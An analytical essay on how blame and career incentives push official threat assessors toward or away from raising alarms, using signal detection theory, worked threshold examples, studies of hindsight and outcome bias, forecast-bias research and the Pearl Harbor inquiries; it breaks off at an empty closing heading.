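# How blame and career incentives push official threat assessors toward or away from alarm

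## Official warnings and the two ways they can be wrong

An official threat assessor is a person or unit that a government pays to judge how serious a danger is, without deciding what to do about it. Scholars have studied intelligence analysts most closely, but storm forecasters, volcanologists and disease-surveillance officials do comparable work, as do the public bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models. An assessor can fail to warn of a real danger or warn of one that does not exist. Both errors harm the public. They may also damage the assessor's reputation, budget or chances of promotion, but these penalties are not necessarily in proportion to the public harm. When they are not, the assessor has a reason unrelated to the evidence to lean toward or away from warning.

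### From analyst to consumer

In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) calls warning the core mission of the 18 agencies and organisations in the American intelligence community. Within an agency, an analyst who follows a country or a weapons programme drafts an assessment. A manager reviews the draft, may send it back, and decides whether it leaves the agency. An approved assessment goes to the consumer, the leader or official who decides whether to act on it. The analyst needs the manager's good opinion to be promoted, and the manager needs the consumer's attention for the unit's work to matter.

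Jack Davis, who had worked for or with the CIA since 1956, wrote that analysts identify and evaluate the options, while policymakers "recommend and choose" (Davis 2003). Officials committed to a policy have a stake in how the facts turn out, and a separate assessor can report facts they would rather not hear. The decision also depends on matters outside the assessor's competence, such as what else the money could buy and which risks voters will accept.

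Intelligence agencies are never completely separate from the elected leaders they serve. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, a 2011 article by the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, describes a trade-off between responsiveness and independence. Leaders may properly ask an agency to reconsider a question, but not pressure it until the answer suits them. Tetlock and Mellers complain that no commission of inquiry has defined where a proper request becomes improper pressure.

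Assessors can also be too distant from their consumers, who ignore assessors they do not know. Davis reports that in 1996 a commission on the American intelligence agencies judged that analysis ignored through this lack of connection was a greater obstacle to useful intelligence than analysis politicised by overly close relations. Davis himself wanted closer ties and offered Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence professionals together produce a single government assessment, as a rough model. He admitted that his picture of it was perhaps romanticised, and that American officials had not always kept policy and intelligence roles separate on Vietnam or Central America.

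Consumers are expected to do more with a warning than with an ordinary assessment. Proctor reports that most writers on the subject count a warning as successful only if it is convincing enough to make preventive action possible. By the looser standard in a handbook of the Pentagon's Defense Warning Network, a good warning enables a decision, which may be to do nothing. The difference affects incentives, because an assessor whose success depends on the consumer taking action has a motive to make a stronger case than the evidence supports.

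### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A warning is either given or not given, and the danger is either there or not, which leaves four possibilities.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The assessor warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The assessor does not warn** | Miss | Correct silence |

A miss occurs when an assessor gives no warning of a real danger, and a false alarm occurs when an assessor warns of a danger that does not exist. Neither term implies fault, since a careful assessor with poor evidence will make both errors.

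Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick signals out of noise, to show how reducing one kind of error increases the other. Their example is telling unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. Unstable regimes tend to produce more alarming evidence, but some stable regimes look shaky and some unstable ones look solid. Where the evidence overlaps, analysts will make mistakes however hard anyone presses them. They can choose only which mistakes to make, by setting a warning threshold, the probability of danger above which they raise the alarm.

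Suppose there are 100 stable and 100 unstable regimes, and the evidence about each group follows a bell curve, with the centres one standard deviation apart. A bold forecaster who warns whenever the chance of instability exceeds 38% will catch about 84 of the unstable regimes and raise 50 false alarms. A cautious forecaster with the same evidence, who waits until the chance exceeds 62%, will raise only about 16 false alarms but catch only 50 of the unstable regimes. Both have the same discrimination, meaning the ability to tell real dangers from harmless cases whatever the threshold.

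Better discrimination moves the curves further apart. With the centres two standard deviations apart, a forecaster who warns above 50% catches about 84 unstable regimes and raises about 16 false alarms. That matches the bold forecaster's number of catches with only as many false alarms as the cautious forecaster raises. Every consumer should welcome this improvement, whichever error they hate more, whereas changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. It is unknown how far real agencies could improve, and Tetlock and Mellers call their performance curves for the intelligence community purely speculative.

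The threshold determines when an assessor speaks up. Inflation means stating a threat as greater than the evidence supports, and deflation means stating it as smaller. If the evidence supports a 20% chance of invasion and the invasion then happens, an analyst who reported 20% did not deflate the threat, and one who reported 60% still inflated it. In practice, a low threshold can tempt an assessor to inflate, because a busy minister may stop reading at "unlikely, but worth preparing for".

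### Davis's dilemma

*Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002), written for the Sherman Kent Center, the CIA's in-house school of analytic method, describes a predicament that applies to every warning service. Analysts who judge threats too cautiously face blame for failing to warn, while those who warn too aggressively face the charge of "crying wolf".

Davis attributes the difficulty to timing. A warning must come early enough for officials to act and carry enough evidence to persuade them, but the evidence is thin at first and often becomes solid only when an attack is imminent. Assessors who insist on proof will therefore usually warn too late, though officials may not believe a warning without it.

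Consumers have good reasons to resent false alarms. Troops, money and the attention of a head of government are all limited, and those devoted to a threat that never materialises can't be used against one that does. Davis recorded a complaint from policy officials that periodic warning reports took little account of the wrenching shift in resources that taking them seriously would require. One senior policymaker was indignant at what he saw as a bureaucratic need to warn to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. Leaders may also believe a warning but not act on it because acting would be expensive or unpopular, a situation Davis calls "inconvenient warning".

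Davis describes a symmetrical dilemma in which assessors can be blamed for missing a threat or for raising a false alarm, but his examples are weighted toward misses. The major surprises he lists, from Pearl Harbor to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, are all misses, as are the specific failures at issue in the official critiques he reviews. Proctor likewise observes that people often use "intelligence failure" to mean failure to warn. This suggests that misses draw more blame, but the evidence is weak. A paper on how to warn better will naturally include many misses, and Davis wrote in September 2002, before the invasion of Iraq and the search for weapons that were not there. He also noted that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a record of warnings that worked. Since failures do prompt inquiries, the assessor's public record consists largely of errors.

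### Why assessors answer for what happened

A fair critic would ask what the assessor could have known beforehand. Two mental habits make this hard, and psychologists have tested both in controlled experiments.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how an event turned out to exaggerate how likely that outcome looked in advance. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported a direct test. Baruch Fischhoff gave 100 students in Jerusalem a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. A fifth of the students read only the passage. The rest also read a sentence that gave one of the four outcomes as the true one, and for most of them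 that sentence was false.

Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who believed a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four passages. In every one, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who did not know the outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

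Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a second group, students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats than did students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Investigators who search the files after an attack run the same risk, because the one cable that pointed to it now stands out from the hundreds that did not. In another experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really did not know.

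In *Hindsight bias*, a later recollection, Fischhoff traced his work on the bias partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's study of how the naval commander at Pearl Harbor came to be blamed for missing signals buried in noise. The original experiment has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat it. Two failed, one of them in 2025, and one, with 890 participants, succeeded. Other research over five decades has found the bias in many settings, so its existence is better established than the size Fischhoff measured.

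Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds are known and fixed. Unlike hindsight bias, it doesn't require the critic to misremember any probability. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

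Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, yet those seven still showed the bias. The study had only twenty students, but its result has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, preregistered their hypotheses and repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings after success and after failure differed by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the original. The gap was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes should not count.

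Judging a decision by its result is sometimes right. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is fair evidence against a decision-maker when the critic does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn from outcomes over a run of similar cases. Outsiders who judge a secret service often don't know what it knew, but a commission with access to the files has less excuse for judging by results.

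None of these experiments involved a minister, a legislature or an intelligence agency, and they measured questionnaire ratings, not damage to careers. Tetlock and Mellers nevertheless list both biases among the reasons agencies are blamed. They think agencies are more likely to be condemned for a wrong answer than praised for rigorous work on a hard question. If they are right, an assessor cannot count on sound reasoning as a defence. But both biases work in either direction, making a failure to warn look negligent after an attack and a warning look foolish after a quiet year. They therefore explain why assessors are blamed for errors, but not which kind of error brings more blame.

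### What can skew an assessment

Fear of blame is one of several things that can lead assessors to state a threat as larger or smaller than the evidence supports. An assessor who fears blame anticipates the inquiry that would follow a mistake and leans toward the mistake that would bring less of it. This can happen even when what the assessment's recipients want to hear has no influence.

A leader who wants a war, or wants to avoid the expense of preparing for one, can pressure an assessor without issuing an order, by making the preferred answer known, and the assessor supplies it. Tetlock and Mellers list "providing the answers policy makers want" among the likely effects of bad accountability, along with defending earlier judgments for their own sake. Pressure from leaders can skew assessments toward or away from alarm, depending on who is in office and what they have promised.

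Assessors can misjudge a threat even when they have no motive to do so. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. According to Davis, they assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran, and they rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it. His account does not mention threatened careers or ministers who wanted reassurance. Some questions are also nearly impossible to answer. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation in calm periods and random guessing in turbulent ones.

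A single miss or false alarm therefore proves nothing about incentives. The three influences can also act on the same analyst in the same week, and the resulting documents may look identical to outsiders. Over time, however, their effects should differ. If analysts fear blame, their assessments should shift after a scandal, away from the kind of error that caused it. If they are under pressure, their assessments should follow the preferences of those in power. Honest errors should follow neither pattern, though they may persist in one direction for years when a whole profession shares a mistaken assumption.

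Davis established that blame can come from both sides, and the experiments show why good reasoning offers little protection from it. It is still unclear whether the incentives, on balance, push official assessors toward alarm or toward silence, and how strongly.

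## How blame sets the threshold for raising an alarm

The warning threshold that best serves the public depends on how much harm false alarms and missed threats do, while the one that best serves a self-interested assessor depends on how severely others punish those errors. Elementary decision theory gives both thresholds, and the difference between them is how far a given pattern of blame shifts the assessor toward alarm or silence.

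### The threshold rule

Suppose an assessor thinks a danger is real with probability p, and must either warn or stay silent. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, each compared with what would have followed from the right call. A warning does harm only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Silence does harm only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

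p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss harms the public 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If the two errors do equal harm, it is 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Meteorologists call this rule cost-loss analysis. They divide the cost of precautions by the loss that an unprotected person would suffer, and advise precautions when the probability of bad weather exceeds the result. This gives the same threshold as weighing false alarms against misses, because a false alarm wastes the cost of the precautions, while a miss incurs the loss but saves that cost. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, uses this reasoning to argue that the shepherd boy of the fable should have raised the alarm even at a 10% chance of a wolf, although up to 90%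 of his alarms might then have been false. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, sets out a similar way of choosing thresholds for monitoring engineered systems and discusses its use for terrorist threats. It adds the condition that the organisation must be equipped to respond.

Someone has to set the public ratio, and elected leaders have good reason to avoid it. Tetlock and Mellers point out that few politicians would admit to any tolerance for missing a radiological bomb attack on an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance makes C_M infinite and the threshold zero, so the agency would have to warn about everything. An assessor who isn't given a ratio must guess, and past punishments are the most obvious guide.

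### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an assessor reviews 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real dangers, and sums up the evidence in each as a single score. Scores for harmless cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for real dangers follow one centred on 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, which signal detection theorists call d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination.

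Before the assessor sees any evidence, the odds of danger are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the danger curve at the assessor's score divided by the height of the harmless curve at the same score. For a score x, the ratio is exp(1.5x − 1.125).

A threshold of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, the same as the starting odds. The assessor should therefore warn whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1, which happens at scores above 0.75, where the curves cross. About 77.3% of real dangers and 22.7% of harmless cases score higher than that, so the assessor catches about 39 of the 50 dangers and raises about 215 false alarms.

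If a miss would damage the assessor's career 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, which is odds of 1 to 100. The assessor then warns whenever the likelihood ratio is above 0.19, which corresponds to a score above −0.36. If a miss would do only 4 times as much damage, the threshold is 20%, and the assessor warns only when the likelihood ratio is above 4.75, which corresponds to a score above 1.79.

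| Cost of a miss to the assessor, relative to a false alarm | Warning threshold | Dangers caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | 48 | 608 | 638 |
| 19 (same as the public's) | 5% | 39 | 215 | 431 |
| 4 | 20% | 19 | 35 | 618 |

The last column shows the public's loss, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 19, and is calculated from unrounded figures. Both distorted thresholds raise that loss by more than 40%. The assessor who most fears misses catches about ten more dangers than the public-minded one but raises some 390 more false alarms. That is about 40 for each extra danger caught, when the public would accept at most 19. The assessor with the 20% threshold avoids 180 false alarms but misses 19 more dangers, which is about nine false alarms avoided for each extra miss.

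In the bottom row, a miss hurts the assessor four times as much as a false alarm, but the ratio for the public is 19 to one, so the assessor warns too seldom. To show that agencies warn too readily, one must therefore show that the ratio is higher for them than for the public, not just that they suffer more for misses than for false alarms. A high proportion of false alarms is not a sign of inflation either, since about 85% of warnings are false even in the middle row.

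### When the assessor reports a probability

Many assessors state a probability and let the consumer decide whether it is high enough to act on. Blame can then distort the probability they report. Suppose forecasts are penalized by their squared error, so that an assessor who reports a probability r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the danger occurs and r² if it does not. The assessor then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Tetlock and Mellers call such scoring value neutral, because it gives equal weight to predicting too low and predicting too high.

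Now suppose superiors multiply the penalty by k when the danger occurs. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

k × p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r².

The penalty is smallest where its slope with respect to r is zero, which is where kp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r. Solving for r gives the best report:

r = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With k = 5, a true probability of 20% becomes 1 / (1 + 0.8), or 56%. With k = 1/5, it becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.8), or 5%. The assessor has multiplied the true odds by k, so probabilities of 0% and 100% stay the same and intermediate ones change the most. At k = 5, the largest shift is from a true 31% to 69%.

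A consumer who knows k can divide the reported odds by it to recover the assessor's actual estimate. A consumer who does not know k cannot tell whether a reported 56% came from an anxious assessor or a calm one. If that consumer acts on any report above 5% and k is 5, the government will in effect act on dangers with a true probability as low as about 1%. Inflated reports can therefore do the same damage as a low warning threshold, even when the consumer has chosen the right threshold.

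### The three parts of personal cost

An assessor is punished for an error only if someone notices it, traces it to the assessor, and decides to punish them. The expected penalty is the chance that all three happen, multiplied by the severity of the punishment. The chance of each step and the severity can all differ between misses and false alarms.

Missed threats are often easier to identify than false alarms. A successful attack leaves no doubt that it happened, but it is often unclear whether a warning was false. A predicted coup that has not come this year may come next year, and some warnings prevent the danger they describe. The difference is small in weather forecasting, where everyone knows by evening whether it rained. Some misses also stay hidden, as when nobody discovers a secret weapons programme.

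Assessors can make both errors harder to see by using vague words. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with an invented assessment of North Korea that would look prescient whether the regime carried on as before, attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or fell in a coup. This vagueness harms the consumer, who may take "could" to mean 20% or 80%, because many sensible thresholds lie between those figures.

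A written warning has a date and usually a known author, so a false alarm is easy to trace to one person. Responsibility for failing to warn tends to be shared by everyone who read the same reports and wrote nothing. For example, it would have been hard to blame any one American analyst for the profession's shared assumption about Iraq before the invasion of Kuwait. A junior analyst may therefore risk more from a false alarm than from a miss, while the director, who answers for the whole agency, risks more from a miss. An inquiry with access to the files can still assign individual blame for a miss if it identifies a manager who held back a draft.

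Punishment tends to be more severe when the visible harm is greater, and a missed threat can kill people while a false alarm may waste only money and attention. But a false alarm also publicly embarrasses a leader who ordered an evacuation or moved troops because of it, and that leader may have more influence than the public over the assessor's next job. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, makes punishment more likely after either error.

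Some invented figures show how the factors combine. Suppose that everyone notices a miss, investigators trace it to a particular analyst 20% of the time, and superiors then punish that analyst half the time. The analyst's chance of being punished for a miss is 10%. Suppose also that people recognise a false alarm as false 20% of the time, its author is always known, and superiors then punish the author 10% of the time. The chance of being punished for a false alarm is 2%. If the punishments are equally severe, the analyst faces a ratio of 5 to 1 and will warn only when the probability of the threat exceeds 17%. That threshold is far too high for a public whose ratio is 19 to 1, which would want a warning above 5%.

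If the agency then starts recording who reviewed each file, investigators might trace 80% of misses to a reviewer instead of 20%. The ratio rises to 20 to 1 and the threshold drops below 5%, even though the punishments stay the same. Real assessors usually care about the public as well as themselves, so their thresholds should fall between the public's and the purely selfish one, and move closer to the selfish one as the personal penalties grow.

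### Inferring a bias from a forecasting record

Outsiders can rarely observe these penalties directly, but they can sometimes infer them from a long record of forecasts by working out which penalties would have made those forecasts sensible. Economists call the rule that assigns a penalty to each error a loss function.

Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, applied this method to the inflation forecasts that the central bank's staff prepare before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates. The staff understated inflation before Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and overstated it afterwards by about half a percentage point. The journal version, Capistrán (2008), dates the understatement from the end of 1968 and the overstatement up to the middle of 1998. Romer and Romer had earlier found no bias, because their data ended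 in 1991 and the two errors roughly cancelled.

Suppose a forecaster's penalty is φ times the square of the error for an understatement and (1 − φ) times the square for an overstatement. When φ is 0.5, the forecaster has no reason to lean either way. When φ is 0.8, an understatement carries four times the penalty of an overstatement of the same size, and the forecaster does best by raising the forecasts until the overstatements add up to four times the understatements. An investigator can work backward from a record in which the overstatements add up to four times the understatements and infer that the forecaster behaved as though φ were 0.8.

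Capistrán Carmona combined forecasts for one to four quarters ahead and estimated φ at 0.80 for the period from Volcker's appointment onward, with a standard error of 0.05. For the earlier period he estimated 0.25, which means an understatement counted only a third as much as an overstatement. He warns that the small sample behind the second estimate, 41 observations, probably distorts it badly.

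Incompetence could also produce a lopsided record, so Capistrán Carmona checked whether the staff had ignored useful information. If they were trying only to minimise squared error, they had ignored some, because private economists' forecasts contained information that would have improved some of theirs. But once he adjusted the errors for the estimated asymmetry, his tests no longer detected any neglected information. This is consistent with cautious forecasters using their evidence well, though a test that finds no fault is weaker support than one that confirms a distinctive prediction.

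He also tested one such prediction, that forecasters shade their figures more when they are less certain. After 1979, the errors were related to disagreement among private forecasters. However, his equation had no constant term, so a steady bias unrelated to uncertainty could have produced the same result.

Even if the estimate of 4 to 1 is right, it doesn't show that blame is the cause. The Federal Reserve both makes and uses these forecasts, and its leaders may have judged that rising prices did more harm than falling short of their target. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman whom Capistrán Carmona quotes, recalled that a central bank takes "far more political heat" for raising interest rates early to prevent inflation than for cutting them early to prevent unemployment. Fear of that reaction would have encouraged the staff to understate inflation, as they did before 1979, but afterwards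 they overstated it.

Rain forecasts provide far more data and show more clearly why it is risky to infer motives from a forecasting record. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 169,163 forecasts that the private American broadcaster issued for 42 places over 14 months. The broadcaster's same-day forecasts gave an average 23% chance of rain, but it rained only 18% of the time. The gap was wider in the warmer half of the year, when the average forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time. When the broadcaster forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained just 5.5% of the time.

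The company had turned odds of about 1 to 17 into odds of 1 to 4, which implies a k of about 4.3 in the formula for reported probabilities. The same k would have turned a true 40% into 74%, but Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, meaning that rain fell about as often as the company forecast. So blame, as the formula models it, doesn't seem to explain the company's forecasts, even though people who get wet without an umbrella probably complain more than people who carry one for nothing.

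They suggest that the company's editing software caused the errors. Its meteorologists adjusted the probability of rain only indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest numerical changes that would fit the new description. The program set the limit for a dry forecast at 29% and seemed to treat all the probabilities below it as nearly equivalent. The forecasts for eight days ahead, which people rarely edited, overstated the chance of rain by 5.2 percentage points, exactly as much as the same-day forecasts did. The company could have had commercial reasons for tolerating these errors, but the record can be explained without them.

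Tests of this kind also need many numerical forecasts. A later study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), collected almost 13 million to compare the National Weather Service with two private companies. Tetlock and Mellers write that American intelligence agencies have historically resisted putting numbers on their judgments, partly because, the agencies say, they deal with unique events. Without such numbers, outsiders have little from which to infer an agency's loss function.

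### Why accuracy is not enough

The political scientist Steve Chan argued in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979) that efforts to assess and improve warnings of war and other strategic surprises must consider the policy setting in which officials make and use the warnings, not just their accuracy.

The example of 1,000 cases supports his point. An assessor who never warned would be right 950 times but miss all 50 dangers. The assessor with the 5% threshold, who serves the public best, would be right only about 773 times. An assessor who wanted to be right as often as possible would use a 50% threshold, catching about six dangers and raising three false alarms. When real dangers are rare, an agency that promotes its most accurate analysts may therefore be rewarding them for not warning.

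Chan also urged caution about explanations that investigators construct after a failure, because retrospective studies contain important biases. One is hindsight. Another comes from studying only failures, which can mislead investigators even if they ignore the outcome. Suppose a commission examines the 11 dangers that the public-minded assessor misses. It will find some evidence of danger in many of the files and may conclude that the assessor should have warned sooner. It will not see the roughly 735 harmless cases about which the assessor also stayed silent, many with equally worrying evidence. Just below the 5% threshold, about 19 harmless cases look the same as each real danger.

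A commission that studies only real dangers cannot tell a skilled assessor from one who guesses. Someone who warned at random in 77% of cases would also catch about 39 of the 50 dangers, but would raise about 735 false alarms instead of 215. Chan also doubted that a more pluralistic intelligence community, a popular remedy at the time, would solve the problems blamed for past surprises, and thought it could make them worse.

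Scholars have only partly taken his advice. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) finds that the academic literature still concentrates on isolated failures, and criticizes it for sorting warnings into successes and failures without defining either. She acknowledges that this division makes it easier to assign praise or blame, but proposes instead to judge separately whether assessors understood the threat in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether leaders were receptive to it.

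Ikani's scheme helps separate the assessor's errors from the consumer's, since an official who warned clearly and early should not be blamed when a minister ignores the warning. She applies it to the British government's warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. All three dangers were real, so the cases cannot show how often the same warning systems raised false alarms.

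## Punishment for missed warnings and the push toward alarm

According to one explanation, officials warn too readily because they have seen superiors remove people whom an inquiry faulted for failing to foresee a disaster. A warning on file protects its author if the danger turns out to be real, so these officials raise alarms they would once have kept to themselves. This defensive warning lowers the threshold for alarm below the level that serves the public. The explanation holds only if threat assessors are punished, or at least fear punishment, and change their warnings as a result. The surprise attack on Pearl Harbor left an unusually full record of who knew what and who was punished.

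### What officers knew before Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Dorn (1995), in a Pentagon review titled *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, counts 2,403 Americans dead and 1,178 wounded, and losses that included eight battleships, ten other vessels and more than 100 aircraft. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the army forces that were supposed to protect it in harbour. Other officers assessed what Japan would do, and Kimmel and Short used that intelligence to decide how to prepare.

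Senior officials had warned of an attack on Pearl Harbor about a year before it happened. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, cites a memo of 30 December 1940 in which Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the naval commandant in Hawaii, cautioned that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. Less than four weeks later, the Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Secretary of War that hostilities could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or its base. He ranked six dangers by importance and probability, with air bombing first and torpedo planes second, and considered the defences satisfactory against the other four. Kimmel and Short received copies of the letter at about the time they took up their commands in February. The letter appears in the first official inquiry's findings, the Roberts Commission's *Report of the Commission Appointed by the President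 of the United States* (1942).

In March the two officers who commanded the army and navy air defences in Hawaii, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote in a joint estimate that the fleet might be attacked from the air with no warning from American intelligence. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, reviews the estimate as part of its evidence. Yet by December, according to the Roberts Commission, the commanders and their principal staff officers all thought the chance of an air raid "practically nil". Kimmel later told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that no intelligence had given him reason to expect one. In *Critical Period*, a part of its report, the Board contrasted his answer with his earlier recommendations, which had treated air attack as the principal concern.

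Washington sent several warnings that autumn. On 16 October it raised the possibility of a Japanese attack on Britain and the United States. On 24 November it said that Japan might make a surprise move in any direction, and mentioned the Philippines and Guam. On 27 November the navy told Kimmel to treat its latest message as a war warning and ordered a defensive deployment. But the navy expected Japan to land troops in the Philippines, on the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or possibly in Borneo, all thousands of miles from Hawaii. The army told Short that day to carry out whatever reconnaissance he thought necessary without alarming civilians.

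Short chose the lowest of three alert levels, which was meant for guarding against sabotage when no threat was expected from outside the islands. He reported to Washington that he had taken precautions against sabotage. Nobody there objected, and he took the silence for approval. Without asking each other, Short assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols and Kimmel assumed that the army was running its radar around the clock.

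Kimmel and Short told the commission that stronger defences after the October warning would have curtailed training or virtually stopped it, and that the situation had not seemed to justify this. A false alarm could also embarrass the person who raised it. On the evening of 6 December, an assistant intelligence officer brought Short the transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan had asked a contact in Honolulu about aircraft, searchlights and ships. An FBI agent found the call alarming. According to the Central Intelligence Group, Short and his intelligence chief indicated that the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

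The Americans had two more chances to raise the alarm the next morning. Between 6:33 and 6:45 an American destroyer and a patrol plane sank a small submarine outside the harbour. The report reached the naval base at 7:12, but nobody issued an alert. At about 7:02 a radar trainee, who had asked to stay on after his station closed, detected a large flight of aircraft about 130 miles away. An inexperienced army lieutenant assumed they were American. The bombing began at about 7:55.

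### The removal of Kimmel and Short

Both commanders lost their posts on 17 December. Time's *The U.S. at War, Shake-Up* reported that President Roosevelt removed them before the members of the inquiry had flown to Hawaii. He also removed Martin, who had warned in writing nine months earlier that a surprise air attack was possible. The warning did not protect Martin, who was also responsible for acting on it.

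The commission reported five weeks later and accused Kimmel and Short of "dereliction of duty". According to a summary of the inquiries by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the hearings were hostile to the two commanders, and the commission exonerated the major political and military figures in Washington. Kimmel and Short received hate mail and death threats. At least one member of Congress wanted to strip them of their ranks and deny them retirement benefits.

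Their official punishment was milder. Dorn notes that they reverted to their permanent two-star ranks and retired at that level, and that nobody brought charges. Kimmel asked for a court martial to clear his name but never got one. Dorn says the immediate reason for removing them was to restore confidence in the army and navy and get on with the war. A government may need to do that however well its officers reasoned, so careful work gives them little protection against this kind of dismissal.

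Seven more inquiries followed, and they spread the blame more widely. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* describes how Navy Secretary James Forrestal and Admiral Ernest King overrode a naval court's gentler view. They ruled that Kimmel and Admiral Harold Stark, the navy's former chief in Washington, were unfit for any post requiring superior judgment. The last inquiry, by the Joint Congressional Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, took some 15,000 pages of testimony from 43 witnesses over 70 days. The resolution that created it barred courts from using service members' testimony against them, which gave them one less reason to keep quiet. By 1946 the official charge against the Hawaiian commanders had softened to errors of judgment.

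The damage to both men's reputations lasted beyond their deaths, and their families were still asking the government to restore their higher ranks in 1995. That year Dorn concluded that responsibility for the disaster should be "broadly shared" but recommended against promoting them. An officer who watched this had good reason to fear being in command of the next base to be surprised. It is less clear whether an intelligence officer had the same reason.

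### Commanders and intelligence officers

The congressional committee criticised intelligence officers. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and the committee thought the army and navy intelligence divisions in Washington had a duty to turn those messages into useful estimates. It found that they had not done so with the skill and imagination the material deserved. In one intercepted message, Japan told its consulate in Honolulu to report at irregular intervals, but at least twice a week, on the ships in harbour, and nobody passed this on to Kimmel or Short. As the Central Intelligence Group quotes it, the committee criticised "the officers in the intelligence divisions" without naming them.

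Dorn states the military principle behind this difference. When an enemy attacks a unit, the commander is accountable, "not the intelligence officer or the sentry". Commanders accept responsibility even for things they could not have known about, in return for the authority to act. So Pearl Harbor supports the claim that governments punish people for being surprised, but most of the punishment fell on those who received the warnings.

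To make intelligence officers' careers safer, the committee recommended that the services choose suitable people, keep them in intelligence work for longer, and make sure that this did not impede their promotion. It evidently thought that specialising in intelligence might hold back an able officer's career, whether his assessments erred toward alarm or away from it.

The inquiries nevertheless gave assessors a reason to warn defensively, because they treated sending a warning and acting on it as separate duties. In early December the navy told Kimmel that Japanese consulates were destroying their codes, which most expert witnesses later took as a sign of war. The committee held that Washington had done its duty by telling him this, and it blamed Kimmel for not understanding what the news meant. An official in Washington who read that finding could conclude that a timely warning would protect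 the sender, even if it was vague about the place and did nothing to prevent the attack. An alarm also puts little burden on its sender when someone else must interrupt training and fly the patrols.

It is unclear whether officials drew this lesson. The inquiries set out to explain one attack and did not compare how often intelligence officers warned before and after it. The disaster, the inquiry and the culprits are well documented, but the record shows only a motive for defensive warning, with no measure of how often it happened.

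### Signals, noise and the demand for certainty

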